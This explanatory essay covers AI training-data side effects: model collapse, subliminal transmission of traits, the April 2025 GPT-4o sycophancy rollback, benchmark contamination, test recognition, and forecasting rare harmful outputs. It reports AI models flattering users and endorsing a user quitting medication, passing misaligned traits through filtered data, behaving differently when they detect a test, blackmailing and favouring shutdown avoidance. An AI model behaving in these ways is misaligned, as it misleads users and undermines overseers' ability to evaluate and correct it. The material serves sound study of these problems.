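$$\theta = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Pew's detector flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, which gives an estimate of its false-positive rate. Visokay and colleagues measured a detection rate of about 72 per cent in tests on English text written entirely by AI. Correcting for both rates raises Pew's figure from 10 per cent to about 13 per cent, so missed pages alone probably do not explain the gap.

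Visokay and colleagues seem to have used a more sensitive setting, since it flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages from before 2022. They also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Until someone applies both methods to the same pages, it is safer to treat 10 and 33 per cent as a range than to choose between them.

Graphite found that the AI-written share of new articles has levelled off, while Visokay and colleagues found that the AI-written share of all web pages is rising faster than before, at about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. Both can be true, because if half of new pages are AI-written, the AI-written share of the whole web will keep rising towards half as new pages join or replace old ones.

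### How rare material disappears

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) examined what happens when each generation of models learns from the output of the one before. It found that later models lost information about the original data, starting with whatever was rare, and named this process model collapse.

Models trained on the output of other models can lose rare facts, mainly because any dataset a model produces is finite. If something appears in a share *q* of documents, the chance that it is missing from a sample of *M* documents is (1 − *q*)<sup>*M*</sup>. A fact that appears in one document in a million has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of a million documents. With ten million documents, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. If the fact is absent, the next model cannot learn it or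 pass it on.

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained it further on Wikipedia articles, then split the articles into pieces of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each piece. They trained the next model on the resulting artificial dataset, which was as large as the original, and then repeated the process.

Later models predicted real Wikipedia text less well. More of their output was text to which the original model assigned a very high probability, but they also produced some text that the original model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a slightly confused account of church architecture. A model nine generations later wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalizing repetition made the later models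 perform even worse.

The decline was much smaller when the team kept a random tenth of the original data in each generation's training. Those models also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the original data may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the experiment that made model collapse widely known suggested that keeping some original data could limit it.

### Refitting a bell curve

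The same loss occurs in a case simple enough to calculate. Draw *n* numbers from a bell curve and compute their mean and their variance, the average squared distance from that mean. Then draw *n* new numbers from a bell curve with this mean and variance, and repeat. The numbers in a sample lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so each round keeps on average only (1 − 1/*n*) of the variance. After *t* rounds the average variance is

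$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}\sigma_0^2 \approx e^{-t/n}\,\sigma_0^2$$

| Numbers drawn each round | Variance left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Statisticians usually correct for the shrinkage by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when they compute the variance. Shumailov and colleagues proved that even with this correction, the variance tends to zero with probability 1 if the sample size is fixed. The average variance over many runs stays level, but only because a few runs reach very large variances. In a typical run with 100 numbers a round, about 36 per cent of the variance is left after 100 rounds. Random errors multiply from round to round, so a fall of 10 per cent followed by a rise of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the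 original variance.

This decline slows in proportion to the amount of data. A bell curve refitted to a billion numbers each round would hardly change in any realistic number of rounds. Language models have other sources of error, however. A network may be unable to represent the data exactly, or training may not find the best parameters. More of the same output does not remove these errors, and each generation can add to them. Even a huge dataset also has few examples of rare kinds of text, so the decline would probably affect African American English, which makes up a tiny share of training data, before it affected standard English.

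### When the old data stays

The bell curve collapses because each round discards all the earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), instead kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, and found that collapse no longer occurred.

The bell curve shows why this makes such a difference. Suppose that each round computes the mean and variance of all the numbers so far, then adds *n* new ones to the pool. By round *t* the pool contains *t* × *n* numbers, and the average variance is

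$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \sigma_0^2\prod_{j=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{n\,j^2}\right)$$

Each round now reduces the variance much less than the last. With 100 numbers a round, the average variance never falls below 98 per cent of the original. When each round used only the latest numbers, the average fell to 37 per cent after 100 rounds.

Adding fresh human data in each generation also helps. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites research showing that regularly adding real data prevents collapse during repeated training. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that other researchers avoided collapse by adding only the newest model's output to the real data, as long as that output was a small share of the total.

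Machine-written data can do harm even without collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* cites a finding by Kazdan and colleagues that models trained on accumulated data do worse than models trained on real data alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean errors that grow without limit, but some researchers define it more broadly. A 2026 review, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describes collapse as highly sensitive to even very small shares of synthetic data. The disagreement is partly about whether a limited loss of quality counts as collapse.

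The assumption that old data stays in the training set is much closer to what developers do. Common Crawl has archived the web since 2008, and developers don't have to discard those snapshots. People also still write new pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the pages in the August 2026 snapshot had no AI-written text.

A model can learn about recent events and new expressions only from recent pages, a third to a half of which may be machine-written. Developers can reduce this share by choosing their sources. Visokay and colleagues found AI-written text on 27.5 per cent of pages from the least-linked sites but only 11.6 per cent of pages from the most-linked ones. On American government and university sites the share was about 6 per cent. But a strong preference for well-linked sites would also remove small businesses and personal pages, which contain much unusual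 writing.

Some evidence suggests that machine-written pages are less varied than human ones. Dolezal and colleagues turned pages into vectors and compared them in pairs. The average cosine similarity was 0.070 for pages with AI-written text and 0.053 for the others, so the pages with AI-written text were somewhat more alike in content. The team found no significant evidence that writing style had become more uniform or that factual errors had increased. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes had become about twice as frequent on recent pages since 2023. Future models could learn such habits from earlier ones even if model collapse doesn't occur.

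How developers choose machine-written text also matters. In the collapse experiment, each model trained on everything the previous model had written. When a developer instead trains a model only on solutions that pass a test, the test supplies information from outside the model. Dolezal and colleagues leave open whether mixing the output of many different models slows the loss of variety.

### A liking for owls

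Subliminal learning is a different side effect, in which a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from data whose content is unrelated to the trait. It needs only one round of training, and keeping the original data does not prevent it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) first reported the effect, and *Nature* published an extended version of the paper in April 2026.

In the main experiment, Cloud and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and thought about them all the time, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. From 30,000 answers they removed any that did not fit a strict number format, and they kept 10,000 of the rest. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these answers for ten passes and asked it for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings. The copy named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared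 with 12 per cent before this training.

The team repeated the experiment with nine other animals and trees, and each student's choices moved towards its teacher's. Numbers from a model with no such instruction, or from a teacher that preferred a different animal, did not have this effect. The preference also passed to students trained on short computer programs, after the team removed every program in which another model found even a subtle reference to the animal.

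### Harmful traits and the failure of filtering

Harmful behaviour can spread in the same way. Earlier research found that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in general. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code and used it as the teacher. They again collected number sequences and removed any that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

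They then gave the student neutral prompts, such as "hey I feel bored", and another model judged nearly 10 per cent of the answers to be misaligned. The rate was zero for GPT-4.1 itself and below 1 per cent for students whose teachers had trained on harmless code.

A more realistic version of the experiment used written solutions to school mathematics problems. The team removed every wrong answer and every solution that another model flagged as even slightly suspicious, which eliminated 56 per cent of the misaligned teacher's output. Even so, about 8 per cent of the student's answers were misaligned, and some recommended murder.

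Several findings make it unlikely that the filters simply missed hidden references. The number sequences used only 16 characters, none of them letters. When the team asked a model to identify the teacher's trait from the data, it did no better than chance. Putting the whole dataset in a prompt, without training on it, did not change the model's preference. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect, so their order must carry much of the information. A filter for harmful content cannot remove a pattern that has no recognizable meaning.

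### Why the models must start alike

In the main experiments, the teacher and student were made from the same model. When Cloud and colleagues paired different models, the teacher's preferences usually did not pass to the student. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same parameters. This pattern is further evidence against hidden references, because a reference to owls should affect any model that can read it.

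The team also proved a theorem that helps to explain the condition. Suppose that a teacher and a student have the same parameters, and that training moves the teacher's parameters by a small step Δ<sub>T</sub> towards preferring owls. The same parameters also affect how the model continues numbers, so its number sequences change slightly as well. The student then takes a small step Δ<sub>S</sub> to imitate the new sequences. If training measures the mismatch by its square, the two steps are related, to a close approximation, by

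$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T = c\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert J(x)\,\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Here *c* is a positive constant, and *J*(*x*) measures how much each parameter affects each output for the input *x*. The product *J*(*x*)Δ<sub>T</sub> is the change that the teacher's step makes to its output. The squared length of this change cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. Unless the two steps are exactly at right angles, which is rare, learning the numbers also moves the student slightly towards preferring owls. If the two models start from different parameters, the student's step depends mostly on that difference and hardly at all on the small change connected with owls.

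The theorem covers one very small training step, taken with access to the teacher's exact probabilities. The experiments used many steps and filtered samples of text, and most of the teachers that preferred owls got that preference from an instruction rather than a change in parameters. The theorem therefore helps explain the effect but does not predict its strength.

The starting parameters do not have to be identical. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a small network, the teacher, to recognize handwritten digits and gave it some extra, meaningless outputs. A student with the same starting parameters learned to copy only the extra outputs, using images of random noise. It could then recognize digits with high accuracy, although it had never trained on images of digits. A student with different starting parameters could do this only if the team first trained it to imitate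 the teacher's original state, and the effect was weaker.

The effect is less consistent in other language models. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, a few preferences passed strongly to the student, but most did not. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of further training that saves computation by adjusting a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones fixed. If this is right, the risk would be smaller when a developer trains all of a model's parameters. However, LoRA does not explain the digit experiment, because that network was trained without it.

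### Evidence from released systems

Both effects are clearer in experiments than in products people use. The collapse experiment used a model with 125 million parameters and, in its most damaging version, discarded all the original data. Researchers could look for collapse in current systems by training identical models on equal amounts of web text from before and after 2022 and testing them on rare facts and expressions. This comparison would still be imperfect, because the web's subjects and authors have also changed.

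The conditions for subliminal learning are easier to find in practice. Companies train new models on the output of their own earlier ones, which may share starting parameters, and Cloud and colleagues showed that preferences could pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, both already released products. But the researchers had deliberately given the teacher models their traits, and the student models trained only on the teachers' output. The researchers say that their prompts were simpler than those in real applications, and that they do not know which traits can pass or whether later training on harmless data would remove them.

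Subliminal learning is less likely to happen through web data, because a crawl mixes the output of many different models with human writing. The risk is probably greater inside a company, where a flawed early version of a model may produce large amounts of training data for its successor. Ten thousand short examples were enough to cause the effect, so the quantity of data is not the main cause. Cloud and colleagues recommend tracking which models produced the training data as well as checking its contents. Their results suggest that choosing a teacher from an unrelated model family would also help, though perhaps not if the student has already learned to imitate that family closely.

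## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

ChatGPT users supply another kind of training data when they rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI used such ratings in an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update was intended to make the chatbot's personality feel more intuitive. The new version did well in OpenAI's tests, but after its release it praised users excessively and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started.

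Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or good for them. OpenAI explained the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025, and in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

### What changed in training

OpenAI updates ChatGPT's model through post-training. It uses several reward signals to score the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, safety, helpfulness and whether users like them. The choice of signals and the weight OpenAI gives each one shape how the model behaves.

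The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, fresher data, and a change to how the chatbot used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably made the chatbot more sycophantic, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI has no evidence that it does so in general.

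### What the tests and the testers found

OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users and sensitive subjects such as suicide. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured it. Anthropic, a rival company, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

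OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving new versions to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes the test. Engineers had made many candidate versions, and the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores went to users. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day when using it.

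The doubts came from experts who talked to the model, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought HH was too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user in exaggerated language. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if that discussion stayed outside the formal review.

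OpenAI released the update because trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The mistake is easier to see in hindsight, since a tester's impression can be a matter of taste. But the A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to earn thumbs-up was likely to do well whether or not its answers were good.

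### Release and withdrawal

The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Another wrote on Reddit that it had endorsed their decision to stop taking their medication, telling them, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". OpenAI declined to comment on this case, according to Gerken's BBC report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*.

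By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night, to reduce the flattery quickly, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the chatbot gets before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Withdrawing the update only partly fixed the sycophancy. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which was itself one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman and other executives had received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person had. The reward added in April therefore cannot have been the only cause of sycophancy in ChatGPT.

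### Why more ratings would not have helped

Suppose that 70 per cent of users approve of an honest answer and 80 per cent approve of a flattering one. If *n* people rate each answer, the typical random error in the measured difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{n}+\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{n}}$$

With 100 ratings for each answer, this error is about 6 percentage points, so the ten-point gap could be partly chance. With a million ratings each, the error shrinks to 0.06 points, and the company can be practically certain that users prefer the flattery. The ratings still don't show whether the answer was true, or whether the user was better off a month later. They measure approval in the moment, and collecting more of them only makes that measurement more precise. Similarly, more text gives a word-vector program a more exact estimate of a prejudice that most of the text shares.

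The effect of the ratings also depends on their weight. If *w* is the weight on user ratings, a simplified version of the total reward is

$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{users}}$$

Suppose the main signal scores the honest answer at 0.80 and the flattering one at 0.75, while the user signal scores them at 0.70 and 0.80, as in the example above.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
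|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The flattering answer scores higher once the weight exceeds one third. A modest change in the weights can reverse which answer training favours without changing either score much. Training repeats this comparison over many answers, so a small difference in reward can add up to an obvious change in the model's personality.

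OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may tire of compliments they liked at first, and a rating of a single answer does not show this. But the loudest complaints came from a subset of users, and the average user may have liked the update. If so, the A/B test measured average approval correctly.

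About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so OpenAI had plenty of feedback. A few hundred answers that careful reviewers had checked for flattery would probably have been more useful than another million ratings. OpenAI's mistake was to treat approval as a goal and give it too much weight. The amount of data made this worse only by making that approval look like solid evidence.

Counting return visits has a similar weakness. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had earlier recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Frequent use is therefore a poor sign that people are benefiting, although the study does not prove that heavy use is harmful, since unhappy people may have used ChatGPT more.

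### What outsiders could check

Anyone with access to ChatGPT could observe the flattery, though a screenshot may leave out earlier messages or personal settings that affected the answer. Outsiders could also compare the system prompts from before and after the Sunday night change, because a user had extracted both from the chatbot and the programmer Simon Willison published the differences. The earlier prompt instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences (Willison, 2025).

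This evidence complicates OpenAI's explanation. On 28 April one of its model designers, Aidan McLaughlin, attributed the problem to a system prompt with unintended effects, as VentureBeat (2025) reported. In its two official accounts, OpenAI instead blamed the training and mentioned the system prompt only among the remedies. Both may have contributed. Measuring how much each did would require running the April model with both prompts, which outsiders could not do once OpenAI had withdrawn it.

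Outsiders had no access to the reward signals, their weights, the trial results or the testers' comments. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries supported the main points of OpenAI's account, including that it gave too much weight to conversations users had liked. But they were partly repeating what OpenAI's teams had concluded. Neither official account describes training the same model without the new reward, which would have been the most direct test of the explanation.

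### Test questions in the training data

The A/B test was misleading because it measured approval. A test that measures the right ability can still mislead if the model has trained on the questions or their answers, a problem called contamination. Researchers usually publish their benchmarks for others to use. People then copy the questions into code repositories and discuss the answers in articles and forums, and the next web crawl collects these pages. Many benchmarks also take their material from existing web pages, which may be in the training data before the test exists.

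Researchers usually look for contamination by searching for *n*-grams, or runs of *n* words, that appear in both the test and the training data. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues searched for shared runs of 13 words, ignoring capitals and punctuation. They cut each one out of the training data along with some of the surrounding text. They left in runs that occurred in more than ten training documents, since most of these were common phrases or legal boilerplate.

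The filter had a bug and failed on long documents such as books. The team discovered this only when it checked the overlap later, and training the model again would have cost too much. Instead, it compared GPT-3's score on each full benchmark with its score on only those questions that had no detected overlap. On a quarter of the benchmarks, the search flagged more than half the questions, but most scores hardly changed when the team left those questions out. A closer look showed that overlap can mean quite different things:

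| Benchmark | Questions flagged | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Three reading comprehension tests | over 90% | The passages inspected were in the training data, but the questions and answers were not |
| Winograd, on what a pronoun refers to | 45% | 132 of the puzzles were in the training data in another format, and the score fell 2.6% without the flagged questions |
| PIQA, on everyday physical tasks | 29% | The score fell 3 points without the flagged questions, with a similar fall for a much smaller model |
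| German–English translation | 25% | The matches were in one language only, with no translations beside them |

Brown and colleagues left several other results out of the paper because nearly all the test text, from Wikipedia and children's books, was in the training data. They also admitted that the unflagged questions might be easier, which would hide the benefit of memorization. Such a difference in difficulty seems unlikely to explain so many unchanged scores, and the scores of small models, which memorize much less, shifted similarly.

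*N*-gram searches miss paraphrases, as *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* (2023) points out. Changing one word near the middle of a 20-word question is enough to break every run of 13. For Gopher, DeepMind used a measure that tolerates some changes and removed training documents that were too similar to test documents. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes this measure, Jaccard similarity. If *A* and *B* are the sets of *n*-grams in two documents, it is

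$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

or the number of *n*-grams the documents share, divided by the number that appear in either. A lightly edited copy of a test document will have a fairly high score. But a 20-word question quoted on a page of 10,000 words would score below 0.001, even with every word unchanged, so this method can miss what a simple search for runs would find. A translated question would escape both.

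### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that leading developers compared their models on. Each comes from a real fault that programmers had fixed in one of 12 public software projects. The model gets a description of the fault and the code from before the repair, and must write its own repair that passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after experts had checked 1,699 problems from an earlier version and discarded many that were unclear or unfair.

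OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports serious faults that this first check had missed. The company audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found faulty tests or descriptions in 59.4 per cent of the problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description did not mention. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

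The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the hardest problems. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the full benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6 per cent. The best published score had just risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, which left little room for honest improvement.

Contamination lets a model get past such faults. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which made the company suspicious. The tests for one problem required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, but the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

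To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI gave another model, GPT-5, the description and solution of each problem. GPT-5 then had up to 15 turns to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to reveal what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original repair, or exact details of the description, for some problems. Claude reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini produced the repair for one problem from its identification number alone. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them to the models it was testing, OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for such leaks.

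OpenAI published examples of contamination but did not report what share of the problems each model had memorized or how much this raised its score. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that OpenAI may also have had a strategic reason to retire the benchmark, since contamination can inflate the scores of its rivals' models. But the audit also showed contamination in OpenAI's own model, and software engineers can inspect the faulty tests.

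Replacing the benchmark proved difficult. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less contamination, but retracted the advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken. Leading models had raised their score on the public tasks from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests that accept incomplete repairs could explain some of these passes.

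### Models that recognise a test

A test with new questions and correct scoring may still mislead if the model detects that it is a test and behaves differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could recognise tests, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, including ordinary chats and coding sessions. For each transcript, a model answered up to five questions about whether the transcript came from a test, and its score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

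The team then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

These figures do not measure how often a model notices a test during its own work, because the researchers asked it directly. The real transcripts came from public sources, which may not represent ordinary use, and the style of the transcripts affected the results. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote the real transcripts accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores.

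Other research suggests that models can distinguish tests from real use without being asked to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and real ones. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), larger models were better at detecting tests, though the study did not compare amounts of training data. Models could learn what a test looks like from the benchmarks and research papers in a web crawl, but nobody has shown that this is where the ability comes from.

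Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does. Li and colleagues did not test this, but they cite experiments in which altering the internal activity linked to recognition changed safety-related behaviour. Claude blackmailed people far less often when it concluded that the situation was a test. Such recognition cannot explain why GPT-4o passed its A/B test, however, because that test used ordinary conversations with real users.

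### What a passed test shows

Passing a test shows that a model did well on particular questions under particular conditions. It is good evidence of how the model will handle similar requests if the questions are new to it, the scoring is sound and the model behaves as it would in real use. A developer can weaken that evidence by training on material like the test, as Anthropic did with some Claude models. A test also gives no assurance about behaviour it does not measure. The GPT-4o update could pass all of OpenAI's required tests because none of them covered sycophancy.

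An average can also hide what happens to a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 typical users would include about seven of them, too few to affect the average. Some of the seven might also welcome a chatbot that agreed with them. Developers need other methods to estimate behaviour too rare to appear in ordinary tests.

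Short tests may also miss problems that develop slowly. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show why a fault in a chatbot's manner can be a safety problem, though they do not show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, and they cannot all be attributed to the April update.

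### What OpenAI changed afterwards

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat faults in personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a release. It said it would block releases based on testers' impressions even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, to announce even small updates, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This last change should help, though people who depend on a flattering chatbot may still say they are satisfied with it.

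Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how developers train their models. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and challenged delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

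Some users complained that the new model was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

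## Forecasting side effects and tracing them to the data

OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery as a fault only after releasing the model, when the quickest full remedy was to withdraw it. Developers can also look for side effects by extrapolating from small tests to heavy use, or from small models to large ones. They can trace a fault to the training examples behind it, or search a dataset for problems before training on it. Researchers have had some success with all these methods, mostly for faults they already had in mind.

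### Behaviour too rare for a test to catch

Suppose that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. If *p* is the chance of such an answer to any one query, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* queries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Queries | Chance of at least one dangerous answer | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
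| 3 million | 95% | 3 |
| 1 billion | practically 100% | 1,000 |

If a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million, a test of 10,000 queries would miss the behaviour 99 per cent of the time, and a billion uses would produce about 1,000 cases. If 10,000 test queries produce no dangerous answer, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That would still allow up to about 300,000 cases in a billion uses.

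Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by calculating the probability that the model would give a dangerous answer, rather than recording only whether it gave one. They can then distinguish between two queries that both received safe answers, even though one had a one in a hundred chance of a dangerous answer and the other one in a billion. They can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, much as Cooper and colleagues did for passages from books.

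Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. If *p*<sub>n</sub> is the highest probability to expect among *n* queries, then roughly

$$-\log p_n = C\,n^{-k}$$

The constants *C* and *k* come from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose, for example, that the riskiest of 100 queries has a one in 10<sup>6</sup> chance of getting a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10<sup>4</sup> chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the formula, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 for 10,000 and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then get a dangerous answer about one time in 60, even though all the test queries had seemed safe.

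To test the method, the team had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from a few hundred queries and compared them with the results for up to 90,000. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of settings, 72 per cent were. The average error there, measured on a logarithmic scale, corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ones.

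The team also forecast whether a model would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. They gave the model questions with two possible actions and varied the instructions that set it up for a job, such as sales or medical advice. When none of the tested instructions had made the model favour the bad action, forecasts of its highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average. Answers to multiple-choice questions like these may not reflect what a model does when it writes freely.

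The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from 10,000 test queries to a billion uses is a factor of 100,000. The test queries also came from the same source as the queries they represented, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails and users find new things to ask. The calculation also requires someone to define the behaviour first, so it would not have revealed GPT-4o's flattery, which none of OpenAI's release tests measured.

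### Faults that grow with the model

Developers routinely train small models to predict how a large one will perform. These predictions are often unreliable for useful abilities, and they can be unreliable for side effects too. A side effect can also increase as the loss falls.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) worried in *TruthfulQA* that models that got better at imitating human text would also repeat more human mistakes. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. In their example, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The best model was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a person. The largest models were generally the least truthful. Among the GPT-Neo models and their successor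 GPT-J, the largest was 17 per cent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

A likely reason is that repeating a common superstition lowers the loss, and a larger model learns to do this better. The comparison varied model size within each family, so it is not direct evidence about the quantity of data.

The scoring favoured small models to some extent. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it made no false claim, so "No comment" scored as well as a correct explanation, and the larger models gave more informative answers. But the larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which gave no credit for vagueness. The team also discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which must have made that model look worse. This filtering is less likely to explain the same trend in models that other groups built. On ordinary trivia questions with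 the same sentence structure, larger models did better, as usual.

A public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, then looked for other tasks on which larger models do worse. It attracted 99 entries, and 11 won a third prize. No entry met the standard for a higher one. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, checked the results on models that the contestants could not use and grouped the winning tasks by four suspected causes:

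| Suspected cause | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| Memorized text outweighs the instructions | Repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake |
| The model imitates human errors | Conclude that P is false, given "if P then Q" and "Q is false" |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Answer a familiar kind of question after someone has added "not" |
| Examples in the prompt are correct but misleading | Judge whether a losing bet was wise, after examples in which every wise bet paid off |

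People had no trouble with these tasks. Crowd workers agreed with the intended answers at least 98 per cent of the time.

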